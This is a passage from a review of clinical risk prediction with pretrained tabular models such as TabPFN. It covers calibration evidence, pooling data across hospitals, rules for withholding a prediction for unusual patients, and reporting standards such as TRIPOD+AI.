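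The first version of TabPFN could take up to 1,000 rows and 100 features. The latest, released in September 2026, takes up to a million rows and 6,000 features, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). It also ranks each value against the training patients' values, which helps with skewed blood tests because a measurement and its logarithm get the same rank. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and *TabPFN-3* (2026) list many medical uses, including predicting acute kidney injury and the level of the antibiotic vancomycin in a patient's blood.

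### How pretrained models do on clinical data

Studies comparing TabPFN with other machine learning methods on clinical datasets have had mixed results. Of the 21 earlier studies that Shaktah and colleagues list, TabPFN did better in seven, other methods did better in seven, and the result depended on the task in the other seven. In their own test, TabPFN 2.5 beat the best conventional model on two of 12 tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC. This comparison slightly favours the conventional models, because they chose the best of 12 after seeing the scores.

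TabPFN did better in Wu and colleagues' comparison, with the highest AUC on four of the six datasets they describe in most detail. Its clearest lead was on the third dataset, where its AUC was 0.846, against 0.810 for the best tree model. High AUCs did not guarantee useful decisions, since each of the ten models found at most 10% of the patients with the outcome on that dataset at the threshold used.

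Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than the tree method XGBoost on diabetes data (0.842 against 0.828) and heart data (0.901 against 0.885), but the differences were smaller than the standard deviations. It scored lower on MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792), two large collections of intensive care records. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN* reports an average AUC of 0.822 for TabPFN, against 0.728 for logistic regression on the same ten predictors, but also reports that its sample is too small to show which model is better.

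*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on calibration. It used a simulation with a fixed true risk for every patient and a preregistered analysis to compare three pretrained models (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) with FLIC, a lightly penalised logistic regression that keeps the average predicted risk equal to the observed rate.

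The pretrained models helped most with very small samples. With 200 patients and an outcome in 10% of them, FLIC's predicted risks were too extreme, with a typical calibration slope of 0.72 to 0.75, while TabPFN-3.5's slope was 1 or slightly above. In 1,000 further simulated settings drawn at random, each pretrained model had a clearly smaller calibration error than FLIC in 25% to 38% of settings, mostly those with small samples and many predictors. No pretrained model had a clearly larger error than FLIC in any of these settings.

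Even with more patients, no model was reliably well calibrated. The table gives the share of 3,000-patient samples that produced a model whose predicted risks were close to the true risks, judged by average risk, calibration slope and calibration intercept.

| Patients with the outcome | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

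Different samples of the same size therefore still produced both good and bad models, even though the pretrained network was the same each time. TabICLv2's poor result came largely from its developers' choice to divide the model's scores by 0.9, which makes every predicted risk slightly more extreme. With a divisor of 1.0, 62% to 71% of its samples passed at an outcome rate of 10%.

Pretrained models also lose accuracy at new hospitals. In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, the AUC was 0.964 on internal test patients, 0.925 on later patients and 0.858 at another hospital. The AUC of 0.995 on the training patients means little, because the model takes those patients' labels as input. By contrast, *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model* reports a calibration slope close to 1 on its held-out test set for acute kidney injury.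 Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3.5 on tables where the test rows came from new groups, such as a new hospital. Tuned and combined conventional networks did best overall, and TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competing models on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

These models also have some instability of their own. An earlier study of column order found that rearranging the features can change their accuracy by a few percentage points. A new release can also change a patient's predicted risk even when the hospital's records stay the same, and Prior Labs released at least three versions between November 2025 and September 2026. A hospital can avoid this by keeping one version and recording its settings. It must also keep the training patients' records, or a stored summary computed from them, because the model needs one or the other for each prediction.

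### Pooling data across hospitals

Training on more patients reduces sampling variation. If five hospitals with 250 similar patients each combine their records, the range of a patient's predicted risk should shrink by a factor of about $\sqrt5$, or 2.2.

Hospitals differ, though, and a pooled model learns their average. Suppose the true weight of a predictor varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and one hospital's own estimate of it has a standard error of $s$. When $K$ hospitals of equal size pool their data, the pooled weight's expected squared error for one of them is

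$$\tau^2\,\frac{K-1}{K} + \frac{s^2}{K}$$

A hospital working alone has a squared error of $s^2$, so pooling is better whenever $\tau$ is smaller than $s$. In the ridge example, where $s$ was 0.16, pooling five hospitals lowers the typical error to 0.11 if $\tau = 0.1$ but raises it to 0.28 if $\tau = 0.3$. Small hospitals have the most to gain, because their own estimates are so poor that adding patients from even a somewhat different hospital improves them.

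A compromise is to start from the pooled weights and adjust them to each hospital's data, with a penalty on their distance from the pooled values instead of from zero. The less data a hospital has, the more its model relies on the other hospitals' data.

The outcome's frequency often differs more between populations than the predictors' effects do. Ebrahim tested models under such differences using stroke and sepsis data. In the stroke data, 80% of the British patients used for training died or became dependent, against 55% in other countries. In the sepsis data, 4.9% of training patients and 19% of test patients died. Every model, pretrained or not, gave risks that were far too high or too low. Refitting the intercept and slope on 500 local patients cut the average calibration error from about 0.21 to 0.02 in the stroke data and from about 0.13 to 0.03 in the sepsis data. In the simulations,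 where the training patients came from the target population, the same correction with only 100 patients often made calibration worse. For example, TabPFN-3.5's error rose from 0.015 to 0.035 in one setting with 500 training patients.

Pooling data from several hospitals can't add information that none of them recorded. When Chekroud and colleagues trained a model on four schizophrenia trials together, it predicted outcomes in the fifth no better than models trained on a single trial. Hospitals also have to agree on units and codes before pooling, since a model trained on creatinine values in two different units would learn to tell the hospitals apart.

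### Declining to predict

A model can also be set to make no prediction for a patient who resembles few training cases. Without such a rule, a support vector machine with a radial kernel gives all very unusual patients the same diagnosis, because every similarity in the weighted vote is close to zero and the formula reduces to the sign of the threshold $b$. A radial basis function network behaves the same way. Networks with rectified linear units instead tend to give such patients risks close to 0 or 1.

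One simple rule adds up a new patient's similarities to all the training patients and withholds the prediction if the total is too low. The effective sample size serves the same purpose for other kinds of model. But similarity becomes less informative as the number of inputs grows. With 160 inputs, most of them yes-or-no, nearly every patient is far from every other, and the rule may withhold predictions for almost everyone or almost no one.

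Another rule is to refit the model on 200 bootstrap samples and accept a decision only if, say, 90% of the refitted models agree with it. In Miller and Blume's simulation, pairs of two-layer networks disagreed 40% of the time about people with a true risk between 0.5 and 0.6. That means roughly 72% of the models gave the majority decision, so the rule would withhold most of these decisions. Lockfisch and colleagues, who trained 50 copies of the same image networks, recommend using a small group of models and withholding the decision when they disagree.

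Neither rule detects a model that is consistently wrong. If doctors rarely tested a certain group, all the refitted models may wrongly agree that its members are healthy. The rules also withhold answers most often from patients with rare diseases or from minorities with few records, who may already get less help from the model. Reports should give the share of patients in each group who received no answer beside the accuracy for the rest, because that accuracy will rise simply from removing the hard cases.

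### What reporting guidance asks for

Two documents now set the standard for reporting and judging clinical prediction models that use machine learning. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for researchers writing up a model. It covers how they chose the number of patients and why it was enough, separately for development and evaluation. It also covers the model-building steps (including tuning), confidence intervals for the performance measures, and any variation in performance between hospitals. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge a finished study, with 16 questions about how the researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover whether the sample was large enough and whether the researchers dealt with overfitting.

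A confidence interval for the AUC describes a whole group of patients, and TRIPOD+AI has no item specifically on whether a refitted model would give the same patient a similar predicted risk. Riley and Collins want researchers to check this routinely when they develop a model. Miller and Blume propose that developers report how much a patient's predicted risk varies across retrainings, how often the decision changes, whether some groups of patients are worse affected, and which modelling choices cause the variation.

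Published studies have fallen well short of even the older guidance. Of the 62 cancer papers from 2019 that Dhiman and colleagues reviewed, five justified their sample size and 11 reported calibration. The papers described how they tuned the settings for 31 of their 152 models. The studies from December 2022 that Tsegaye and colleagues reviewed were no better at justifying their sample size. Both reviews cover papers published before TRIPOD+AI, so they can't show whether it has changed anything. Fewer than half of the models in the 2019 papers were available or described in full, so other researchers can't test most of them on new patients.
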